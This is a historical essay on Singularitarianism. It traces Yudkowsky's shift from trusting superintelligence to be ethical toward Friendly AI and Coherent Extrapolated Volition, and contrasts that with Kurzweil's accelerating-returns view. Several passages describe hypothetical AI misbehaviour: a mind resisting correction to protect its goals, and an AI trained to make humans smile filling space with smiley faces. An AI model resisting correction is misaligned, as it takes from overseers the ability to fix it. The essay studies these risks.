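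So a Singularity "for everyone" means a shared fate, which may be terrible. The hope of a good outcome belongs to Apotheosis, a descriptive principle that a Singularitarian may drop. Yudkowsky wrote that he was working to end death, poverty and cruelty. But he also wrote under Solidarity that a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence kills us all, might still be a goal that humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. In July 1999 he had reminded the Extropians that his first allegiance was "not to humanity". Jim Fehlinger complained in January 2001 that Yudkowsky seemed not to care what happened to people in the end, provided they lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence. Even after Yudkowsky revised them three months later, the Principles gave some support to that complaint.

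Yudkowsky doubted that a Singularity for only some people was possible, because he thought any technology that powerful would affect all humans in the same way. He still made Globalism part of the definition. He feared that people who wanted a private Singularity would take over the word, and that outsiders would then correctly call the movement Nazis.

### The argument with den Otter

A member of the Extropians list who signed as den Otter held views similar to those of the posthumanist in the Principles. In March 1999 he wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He trusted nobody else with that much power, because he thought even the kindest person might become murderous after such a change. He expected uploading to remain too expensive for ordinary people, so he advised transhumanists to get rich. He differed from the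 posthumanist of the Principles in proposing a small group whose members would all upload at the same moment.

Yudkowsky answered that this plan failed on its own terms. If humans who become superintelligent are hostile to everyone else, only one person can win, and a person picked at random has one chance in six billion. Everyone who understands this will sabotage everyone else's attempts, so even a well-placed contender has no more than one chance in a hundred. He concluded that a selfish person would do better to help create a benevolent AI as fast as possible. By March 2000 he was giving den Otter's plan at most one chance in a thousand, and the AI route between 10 and 70 per cent.

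These numbers are guesses, and den Otter thought the higher ones somewhat optimistic. But Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on numbers, that anyone who can build a superintelligence that reliably serves one master can also build one that reliably protects everybody, because whom it serves doesn't affect whether it works. If this is right, a selfish project is no easier than a shared one. Den Otter's best reply was that an upload can outsmart other uploads or make deals with them, whereas an ordinary human facing a superintelligent AI can do neither. He was right about that, but uploading first would keep him in control only if he survived the process with his mind intact, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

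### Whether transhumanism was selfish

Yudkowsky wrote that a number of transhumanist ethical philosophies were selfish "in a foundational sense", meaning that they justify everything, including charity, by what the individual gets out of it. He attributed this to an overreaction against communism.

More's Extropianism fits the description up to a point. He regarded benevolence as a virtue, by which he meant a disposition to be helpful, not "an obligation to sacrifice our interests". One reason he gave was that kindness tends to bring kindness in return. His position was still very different from den Otter's. When the two argued in 1999, More said that total control would not be desirable even if he had it himself, because even superintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange.

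The description fits badly outside Extropianism. Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wanted to abolish suffering in all animals, and Bostrom describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement "safely available to all persons". The movement's common statements were compatible with both sides. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft on which More, Pearce and den Otter had commented, claimed a moral right to enhancement for "those who so wish" and did not mention any duty to share it. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists all three commenters among its original authors. A later wording, in the *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential*, does ask for concern for the interests and dignity of all people.

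Den Otter, who wanted the future for himself, and a man who wanted to end all suffering both helped write transhumanism's founding declaration in 1998. The principle of Globalism would have kept den Otter out of the Singularitarians, which is the clearest way the Principles set the movement apart from transhumanism.

Yudkowsky soon stopped presenting egalitarianism as a difference between Singularitarianism and transhumanism. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, Yudkowsky (2001) responded to xenophobic posts on the Extropians list by describing both as "basically egalitarian philosophies". He argued that if the whole world is worth a quadrillion dollars and an egalitarian superintelligence creates a thousand times as much, it no longer matters who owned what before. This gives people a reason to want an egalitarian superintelligence, but it assumes that the superintelligence will share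 and gives no reason to expect that.

### What the Singularitarians kept

Yudkowsky named transhumanism and Extropianism as the movement's intellectual heritage, and traced them back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", a belief in markets without a state, to libertarian science fiction. The distrust of leaders in the principle of Independence and the hostility to regulation in Nonsuppression both come from this heritage.

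Nonsuppression was a real test for someone with his views. He expected nanotechnology to lead to "a planetwide and very short war", and he wanted AI to come first, yet he opposed any attempt to ban or regulate nanotechnology. He gave four reasons:

- Some transhumanists thought nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI was the danger. If each side tried to suppress the other's technology, both would lose to people with less foresight.
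- A ban in Western democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists.
- Fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI.
- Nobody understands the future well enough to be trusted with such decisions. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires".

The last reason is awkward for a movement that had picked one technology and set a date for it. Rushing a technology forward would seem to require as much knowledge as holding one back. Yudkowsky could answer that only holding back takes coercion. In *The Plan to Singularity* he was ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade them by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary.

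Most transhumanists would have objected to little of this. Max More favoured careful development of powerful technologies but refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement", and the draft that Bostrom posted in 1998 presented openness to new technology as preferable to prohibition.

Only some Singularitarians defined the Singularity by smarter minds, and Yudkowsky did not require them to. Worley's FAQ opens by describing the Singularity as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast", and mentions smarter minds only as the cause, through an AI that keeps designing faster processors for itself. Worley also suggested that newcomers read the Transhumanist FAQ first, because most questions about Singularitarians were really about transhumanists.

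### Four cases

Someone who wants to be the first and only upload satisfies Activism and Ultratechnology, because she works hard for a greater-than-human mind and uses technology to get it. She fails Globalism because she would not count it as a success if a stranger uploaded first. Her belief that the first upload will take everything does not disqualify her, since a Singularitarian may believe it too.

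A cryonics member who does nothing to advance AI can still be a transhumanist. She may also expect the Singularity and count on it to revive her, but paying for her own preservation doesn't make a smarter mind more likely, so it doesn't satisfy the principle of Activism. She would begin to satisfy it if she gave the Singularity Institute some money when it asked, and she could keep her cryonics arrangements.

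Someone who believes in the curves of technological progress and waits for the progress they predict is a Singularitarian in Mark Plus's sense. Yudkowsky's sense of the word excludes this person because he is waiting, not because of how he defines the Singularity, since the Principles allow his definition. Believing that the Singularity is inevitable doesn't exclude him either. Worley also believed this, and took it as a reason to work on making the Singularity safe.

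The meaning of "Singularitarian" has since drifted back towards Plus's definition. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses the word for people who share "an integrated set of views" about artificial general intelligence, which would include someone who only waits for the Singularity. Lincoln Cannon refuses the label in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016) because he doesn't advocate the Singularity in itself. He advocates the transformation of humans into compassionate superintelligence, and if he worked for that through technology and for everyone, he would still be a Singularitarian under the Principles.

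An online commenter on the Institute's change of name called Singularitarians a subtype of transhumanists who focus on the intelligence explosion rather than on nanotechnology, life extension, cryonics or cyborg art, and who do something about it. He saw a possible exception in a game theorist who might start working on safe AI to do good and advance a career, without caring about the rest of transhumanism. He thought there might be nobody like this yet.

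Under the Principles, such a researcher could be a Singularitarian. Career motives or a lack of interest in technology for its own sake would not rule them out. They qualify if they want to help create a superintelligence that is safe for everybody, because they are then acting to bring the Singularity about, but not if they would rather nobody ever built one and only want to limit the damage if somebody does.

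"Subtype" is therefore accurate for the people who called themselves Singularitarians around 2000, who came out of transhumanism and kept most of its attitudes. It is less accurate for the definition, which a person could meet without wanting to overcome any human limit. The commenter's two criteria also omit Globalism, so someone who wanted to be the first and only upload would meet them. Singularitarianism differed from transhumanism because it was a commitment to work for one event and share its outcome with everyone, but most people who made that commitment were still transhumanists.

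## How benevolence became a goal separate from intelligence

People can commit to sharing the outcome of the Singularity without knowing whether it will be good. In his first years as an advocate, Yudkowsky thought it would be, because a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up this idea in stages between 1996 and 2004, and came to see benevolence as something programmers must design into a mind separately from its intelligence. The stages are easy to date because he argued most of this in public, much of it on the Extropians list.

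### A mind that questions all its goals

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians. He meant it to persuade readers that they could not understand beings smarter than humans and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. He called the future superintelligences Powers, a word from Vinge's fiction, and was sure they would be ethical.

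Twirlip of Greymist asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, since to Twirlip the meaning of a chicken's life was to be food. Yudkowsky replied in December 1996 with the reasoning behind his confidence:

1. A mind does well to ask what each of its goals is for. If you are crossing the room for a tissue and notice one beside you, you can stop.
2. Most goals serve other goals, and the chain ends in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied without justifying them.
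3. A mind that questions every goal will therefore form the idea of a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life, compared it to a First Cause, and expected it to hold for all observers.
4. A mind that cannot find this goal yet will make finding it an interim goal, as he had done himself.
5. If such a goal can override the built-in ones, the mind will be ethical.

He thought that a mind one stage beyond ours would automatically question every goal and could take in all human knowledge as easily as we take in a picture.

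The argument has two weak points. A mind can look for a self-justifying goal without there being one to find, and the "if" in the last step assumes most of what Yudkowsky wanted to prove. People still like sugar after they learn why evolution gave them the taste for it, and a superintelligence might notice that its goals have no deeper justification and keep pursuing them. Yudkowsky mentioned the condition but dropped it when he concluded that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

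He also concluded that designers should leave out anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because built-in rules might backfire. He predicted kindness to humans but did not require it. If our lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he wrote, he did not ethically care whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms.

### The doubts of 1998

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that large parts of his 1996 essay were wrong. His philosophy had been suspiciously agreeable, since he had taken "ethical" to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. In September 1998 he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure this would stop them from taking people apart if efficiency required it. He said he could accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the human race.

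He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity stayed about the same while the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He valued this because it let him judge the arguments calmly, but it also meant that even very strong evidence of danger would not have changed his plans.

Bostrom made the central objection on the list that December, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered it. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to accept that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he questioned whether it would act on that knowledge, a point he later generalised as the orthogonality thesis. He wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and to tie those drives to a moral system that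 placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", because the programmers might choose the wrong values. He challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, the AI might keep people alive for trillions of years but forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers, "not a particular set of answers". He thought it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to us.

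He was right that a fixed set of values could go badly wrong. But he had no answer to Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and caring about it. He could only "hope and pray" that an AI would converge on the right values as it developed.

The next day Yudkowsky wrote to the list that he had been happy with his prediction of ethical Powers until he admitted to himself that he "had no idea what 'ethical' meant". He had really predicted titanic powers with a purpose he could not foresee and no reason to spare anything in their way. He had also predicted that this would be good, and that we would approve of it if we were intelligent enough. In 1998 he used this test of what we would approve of if we were more intelligent as a reason to leave the Powers alone, and warned that trying to coerce the Singularity would "put us in hell". In 2004 he made the same test part of his design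 for a benevolent AI.

Yudkowsky still expected that intelligent minds would agree. In March 1999 he wrote that with enough superintelligence he and another member of the list would arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with".

### The argument from undiscovered arguments

Yudkowsky made his best case for relying on intelligence in *The Singularitarian Principles*, under the descriptive principle called Intelligence. He called intelligence "the essence of morality" because it is the essence of decision and of thought. He admitted that this was vague, but his argument for it is clearer. He argued that when we defend a moral view with a sophisticated argument, we imply that people before anyone had thought of the argument would have got the matter wrong. He included his past selves among them, and said that without what he had learned in the previous five years he would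 get everything wrong.

He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found as he had already found. If so, any moral code written down today will probably be mistaken, and it would be better to create minds that can find the missing arguments. He called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

The Singularity then becomes a moral project with no moral content specified in advance. Under Apotheosis, the principle about hoping for endless growth, Yudkowsky counted 150,000 human deaths a day and said that he was working to stop them. But he would not hold a superintelligence to his own aims, and he refused to hope for any future that went against "the ultimate good". He allowed that superintelligences might be right if they decided to break us up for atoms, and that we would agree with them if we understood the issues.

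This is a strong argument for moral humility but a weaker one for creating new kinds of minds, because people with ordinary human brains, such as the abolitionists, found all the arguments that earlier generations lacked. With more thought, unenhanced humans might find many of the arguments still missing, so Yudkowsky also needed to show that some are beyond human reach, or that waiting for humans to find them would do too much harm. Bostrom's objection applies here too, since a mind could discover every moral argument without being moved by any of them.

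In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote under "Apotheosis" that he had once been certain that "superintelligent meant super-ethical (probably true)" and that this meant something like kindness and love. He now marked the second belief "unknown", and added that things had become "a bit more complicated" since the invention of Friendly AI.

### The positions he reversed

Three months before that revision, on 16 January 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians which of his positions had changed over the years. His default assumption had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI, and he gave three further examples:

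| Question | Earlier answer | Answer in January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Could it take additional effort to make a superintelligence friendly? | No | Yes |
| Will individual humans be able to opt out of the Singularity? | No | Yes |
| When will the Singularity occur? | 2025 | 2008 |

Benevolence became a separate goal with the answer about additional effort. If friendliness can take extra work, people could build a superintelligence and still not get what they wanted from it. Yudkowsky had added this work to the project while also moving the expected date 17 years earlier.

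Yudkowsky was replying to Fehlinger's complaint that he did not care what finally happened to humanity. Another member, Dale Johnstone, had defended him by suggesting that by "humanity" he meant human-ness, not the people then living. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it better than he had. He also claimed to have believed since first hearing of the Singularity that it involved no conflict of interest with humanity. This is hard to reconcile with his September 1998 post, in which he was prepared for the Powers to take everyone apart.

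In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained what had changed his mind. For a year or two he had thrown out every goal he could and kept only what followed from the possibility of an objective morality. He reasoned, as a kind of wager, that if nothing objectively matters, no choice is better than any other, so only the possibility that something does matter should affect what we do.

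Then he realised that even an objective morality might require some starting content, so a superintelligence that began with none might never reach it, however well it reasoned. Once he was thinking about what that content should be, he could also accept that objective morality might be impossible and that some choices would still be better than others. Programmers therefore had a reason to give an AI some values at the start, whether or not objective morality existed.

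### Creating Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length design, in June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them once it can make real-world plans, and that stays this way however far it develops beyond them. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being less intelligent or believing something false, since it would outgrow both.

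He still did not want to hand the AI a fixed code. The aim was an AI that could do moral philosophy at least as well as a human, so that it could start from its programmers' views and correct them where they were wrong. The design works in three steps:

1. The AI treats its goal as something it knows only in part, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about that goal.
2. It learns the reasons behind people's moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves.
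3. It regards its own design as the result of what the programmers intended, and repairs anything that departs from their intention, much as a typist who sees "frqendly" on the screen replaces the "q".

Yudkowsky illustrated the first step with a numerical example. An AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly, and believes that programmers usually object to unfriendly actions and almost never to friendly ones. If the programmers object to this action, the AI becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it is unfriendly. An AI that accepts that its goal may be wrong has a reason to consider their objections, whereas one whose goal was correct by definition would resist correction, because changing the goal would make the AI stop pursuing it.

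His example for the second step is a proposal to give only half weight to the requests of people whose surname ends in "p". Most of us would reject it because we see no reason for it. Someone might defend it by claiming that these "Pfolk" are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. We could answer that this is false, and that people are morally equal anyway. An AI that had stored only the verdict about Pfolk would have no basis for judging a similar proposal about surnames ending in "q", but one that had learned the reasons could reject it. It could also detect that a programmer's moral belief depended on a factual error, correct the error, and work out what the programmer's principles then implied.

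Yudkowsky concluded, very tentatively, that such an AI would have "all the structure of a human philosopher" and that, with enough moral content, it could handle any moral problem a human could. He also saw a risk that an AI would start to improve itself rapidly before it could use any of the reasons its programmers were trying to teach it, because moral philosophy takes a great deal of intelligence.

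Yudkowsky wanted the AI's finished morality to depend on what humans have in common, not on who the programmers were. He argued that if we add up everyone's desires, the selfish ones cancel out because each favours a different person, while the altruistic ones reinforce one another, like the light in a laser. This is plausible for selfishness, but many people also believe that wrongdoers ought to suffer, and such a belief would add up just as well as altruism, whether or not it is wise.

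### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky proposed a way to deal with the fact that many human wishes are foolish. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that an AI should begin from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

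In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he has to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Knowing more facts is enough to settle the question of the boxes, but here the AI must also consider what sort of person Fred wants to be.

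To do this for everyone, the AI would go through five steps:

1. It models the minds of the people now alive.
2. It works out how their wishes would change if they had more knowledge, more time to think, more of the character they would like to have, and more contact with one another.
3. It estimates how far to trust the result. Trust falls if the prediction is uncertain, if a person's wishes contradict one another, or if the person as they are now would find the result hard to understand.
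4. It acts where the extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
5. It asks what kind of AI, if any, people would want on reflection, and then rewrites itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the fourth step before he had finished the essay. Two days after writing a first version, he decided that he had confused a starting procedure with a description of the world people should live in. Rules that forced a compromise between people's wishes might make it too hard to move on to better rules. He kept both the mistake and the correction in the published text, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

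In 1996 Yudkowsky expected wisdom, meaning good judgement about which goals are worth having, to come with intelligence. In his 2004 design, wisdom comes from people, and the AI uses its intelligence to work out what their better judgement would be. He wanted the AI to aim for "humane", which we wish we were, rather than "human", which we are. He also wanted it to allow for moral growth, because our descendants may see some ordinary custom of ours the way we see slavery.

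He argued that a list of commandments could not do this, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and an AI with ten principles would ignore everything they left out. It might, for example, keep us from harm at the cost of our liberty. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers about to build the first superintelligence who sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They would reject advice to adopt his values, but they might accept advice to distrust their present selves and consult an extrapolated version of the whole human race. They would want him to follow the same advice, and he concluded that he should.

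Yudkowsky raised several difficulties himself. He hoped that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", but said he wasn't sure, and conceded that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. He wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Programmers would also have to decide what counts as knowing more or growing up together, and different starting definitions might lead to different results, each best by its own standard.

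It would also be hard to check the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But people from 1800 would be horrified by parts of the year 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might veto a good future because it was strange. If nobody looked, a mistake in the procedure might go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. Yudkowsky left open whether he would need a judge.

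By this time he described his first theory as "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder". He said he had made it at sixteen and had not acknowledged a problem until he was twenty. He never gave up his objection to fixed codes, which was not part of the blunder. It was his reason for leaving morality to the superintelligence in 1998 and for referring the question back to humanity in 2004.

### From hurrying the Singularity to trying to stop it

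Yudkowsky also reversed his 1996 view that a very intelligent mind would question its goals and might replace them. He later expected it to protect them, and explained why with an example about Gandhi. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want to kill people now and knows what the pill would lead to. A mind that can rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives for the same reason. The future may therefore depend on the goals of the first mind that is smart enough to improve itself.

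Treating benevolence as a separate goal removes much of the original case for building superintelligence quickly. By Yudkowsky's figure, reaching superintelligence a day sooner would save 150,000 lives, provided that it is automatically benevolent. If somebody has to design the benevolence, a faster project saves lives only if that work is finished in time.

Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion immediately. In *Creating Friendly AI* he still weighed the danger of a faulty AI against that of a nanotechnology war. In its policy chapter he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for AI projects with a plus sign.

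By 2004 Yudkowsky was more worried about progress in hardware. More computing power, he wrote, made it easier to build a dangerous AI by trial and error but did not help at all with making one friendly. He feared well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital more than he feared terrorists, because the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first. An AI they trained to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

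The Singularity Institute's aims changed as well. Yudkowsky had founded it, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to accelerate the development of AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues later described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. By 2024 the institute, renamed MIRI, had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default and had made policy and public communication its priorities. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued against building superintelligence with current methods.

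Yudkowsky now regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier, including *The Singularitarian Principles* and *Creating Friendly AI*, as "completely obsolete". The institute he founded to speed up the Singularity now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better and can secure them against misuse.

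## The view that the Singularity is accelerating technology, and how it took over the word

Most people who know the word "Singularity" learned it, directly or indirectly, from Ray Kurzweil. He was already a well-known inventor when he took it up. Time credits him with 39 patents and the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, whose first customer was Stevie Wonder. He became interested in the future for business reasons. In his experience, most inventions failed because the timing was wrong, even when the engineers could get them to work. So he tracked how fast computers, memory and communications were improving, and tried to design for the machines that would exist when his products were ready.

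By 2005 this view had grown into a theory of history. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The change has to go beyond new gadgets and reach the ideas people live by, including their idea of death. The definition does not mention minds greater than ours, which appear in his account as one product of the acceleration. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity itself not until 2045.

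In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil says that before the Singularity, machines will match human intelligence, tiny robots will work in our bodies and brains, and people will live much longer. He calls all of this "just the precursor". In his account, the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people who have not enhanced their own intelligence cannot follow the progress. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

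### The evidence for accelerating change

Kurzweil's main claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that technology grows exponentially. It multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount, and people tend to notice this growth late. His example is a lake owner who watches for lily pads that double every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. He goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the lake, and seven doublings later they cover the whole lake and have killed his fish.

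Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explains the growth by two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of progress produces better methods, which people use to create the next stage. In the second, success attracts money, which makes the rate of growth itself increase. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s. By 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars and correspondingly large research budgets. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published exchange, Kurzweil reported that the doubling time of computer power had shrunk over the twentieth century from three years to two, and then to one.

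The price of computing is Kurzweil's best evidence, because it has a clear unit (calculations per second for a given sum) and a record more than a century long. He also uses it to answer the objection that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, must end. He agrees that it must, but by his count Moore's law is the fifth technology to keep the price falling. When engineers reached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, transistors took over. The price also kept falling through two world wars and the Great Depression.

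He has good examples of experts who missed a trend of this kind. In 1990 some biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year transcribing only one ten-thousandth of it. The work was finished in 2003. In the mid-1980s the Internet had only tens of thousands of nodes, and people who saw it add a few thousand a year expected little from it. But the number was doubling every year, and a decade later there were tens of millions.

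Kurzweil does not claim to know which company or design will succeed. He compares technology to a gas. Physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well, although nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is helpful, but physicists can explain why the molecules average out, whereas Kurzweil relies mostly on the curves having been smooth so far.

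Kurzweil's longest trend is less convincing. He charts major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, plotting how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten, the events fall roughly on a straight line. To show that he had not picked only events that fit, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and found the same line.

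Using the lists answers the charge that the events were hand-picked, but the lists probably share a bias, because their compilers know the recent past in more detail. Part of the chart's pattern is also built in. If an event happened a hundred years ago, the next one on the list must have come within a hundred years, so the gaps after recent events must be short whatever the true pace of change.

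Kurzweil's best-known number has a similar problem. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text on a University of Southern California website, introduces his Singularity with the claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress. Kurzweil's figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century adds up to 20,460 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and a continuous calculation gives about 15,000. The arithmetic is fine for a rough estimate, but a "year of progress" has no unit. We can count calculations per second, but nobody knows how to measure the progress from penicillin and the telephone on a common scale.

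Defining the Singularity by pace also makes it hard to date. Kurzweil writes that we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. But an exponential curve has no such point, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. People at every point on it see slow growth behind them and steep growth ahead. Kurzweil himself says that growth rates will stay finite and that the Singularity will look like a break in history only to unenhanced humans. The date 2045 therefore cannot be derived from the curve alone. Although he defines the Singularity by technology, he chooses its date by comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence.

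### Love, beauty and the Singularitarian who reflects

The Singularitarians' complaint about "bigger and better gadgets" doesn't fit Kurzweil very well. He expects technology to include the human brain's emotional and moral intelligence as well as its problem-solving. He thinks the Singularity's most important implication is that our technology will match and then far exceed the best human traits. He also regards these machines as human, even if they are not biological, because they will come from our civilisation.

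When asked where God fits in, Kurzweil answers that religious traditions describe God as having unlimited intelligence, knowledge, creativity, beauty and love. Biological and technological evolution both produce systems with more and more of these qualities, so he sees evolution as a spiritual process that moves towards God without ever reaching him. He expects the Singularity to be an explosion of these higher values.

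This hope is larger than the hope for faster computers, and it has much less evidence behind it. Kurzweil's book contains more than forty graphs of information-based measures, but a graph of how much computing a thousand dollars buys is not evidence about love. He calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will also amplify our ability to act on destructive inclinations.

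One chapter of the book is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". By "singularitarian" Kurzweil means someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. This is closer to Mark Plus's definition, which required only belief, than to Yudkowsky's, which required action. Kurzweil's own reflections led him to take supplements and medication to slow his ageing, in the hope of living until biotechnology and then nanotechnology could extend his life indefinitely. Like paying for cryonics, this would not satisfy Yudkowsky's principle of Activism.

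### "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity"

Yudkowsky made his main criticism three years before the book came out, on SL4, the mailing list where Singularitarians argued in the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel had suggested there that Kurzweil was helping people understand the Singularity partly to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil wanted to predict the Singularity and had no interest in influencing it.

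He based this partly on two things he had heard Kurzweil say. In a discussion with Vinge, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but did not expect the Singularity to start overwhelming human understanding before 2040. At another meeting, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil answered, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course."

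Yudkowsky found both statements bizarre, and concluded that Kurzweil was using "Singularity" for "the ordinary progress of technology". In this picture, industry produces superhuman AI as it once produced cars, and then continues at the pace already projected. Kurzweil's timeline had $1,000 buying one human brain's worth of computing, and a thousand brains' worth a decade later, as if nothing in between would change the pace. For Yudkowsky and Vinge, the Singularity was whatever followed from the first greater-than-human mind, and industry mattered only because it led to that mind.

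Yudkowsky's other charge was that Kurzweil saw any call for action to improve the chances of a good Singularity as a weakness in his argument, since it implied that the Singularity might go badly, or fail to happen, if nobody acted. This would also explain why Kurzweil always spoke of building AI by copying the brain region by region. That approach was easy to defend on television, whereas a general understanding of intelligence might bring AI sooner but was harder to promise.

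Yudkowsky did not accuse Kurzweil of dishonesty, and thought his work was probably a net benefit because some of Kurzweil's readers would search for "Singularity" and find the Institute. But he called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" rather than a man with a cause. Yudkowsky would think better of Kurzweil's altruism if Kurzweil used his next book to urge students into relevant professions, or gave some money to brain-modelling research.

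### How far the charge holds

Some of what Yudkowsky wrote about Kurzweil was wrong at the time. Four months earlier, in the exchange with More, Kurzweil had said he shared More's antipathy towards "passive singularitarianism", More's term for waiting to be saved by other people's work. Kurzweil wrote that technology could go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity, and that "We do need to keep our eye on the ethical ball." He also wrote that copying the brain was not the only way to achieve human-level AI, and used it as proof that at least one way existed, which is the argument Yudkowsky said Kurzweil would never make.

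In the same exchange he explained the gap between 2029 and the 2040s. A machine that could pass for human in conversation would be a milestone, but it would not immediately change what people are. That would take longer, as biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies matured. The gap is bizarre only if the Singularity is the first superhuman mind, and the two men disagreed about that.

Kurzweil left less room for action than the Singularitarians did. He told More that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible" and compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. In *The Singularity Is Near* he recommends plenty of action, most of it protective. He asked Congress for a crash programme against engineered viruses and wanted far more spending on defences of this kind. He also discussed Yudkowsky's work on keeping a self-improving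 AI friendly, though he concluded that an open market would do more to give technology humane values. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense works both to bring the Singularity about and to make it safe, but Kurzweil thought it was coming anyway, which left only the work of making it safe.

The charge that smarter minds leave Kurzweil's progress unchanged is harder to judge, because they play a large part in his account. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, and says they would first make themselves more intelligent still. Once they were a million times smarter and faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. He also says that the speed of human thought will no longer limit technological change. This is very close to Good's intelligence explosion.

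But Kurzweil then says that the accelerating cycle of machines improving machines is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for the trend so far. People had objected that the acceleration must stop when humans can no longer keep up. Kurzweil answers that machines will take over and so "enable the trend to continue". In his account, greater minds keep progress on the curve, much as transistors did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. The formula he showed More for the price of computing has the calendar year as its only variable, so it stays the same when machines overtake us.

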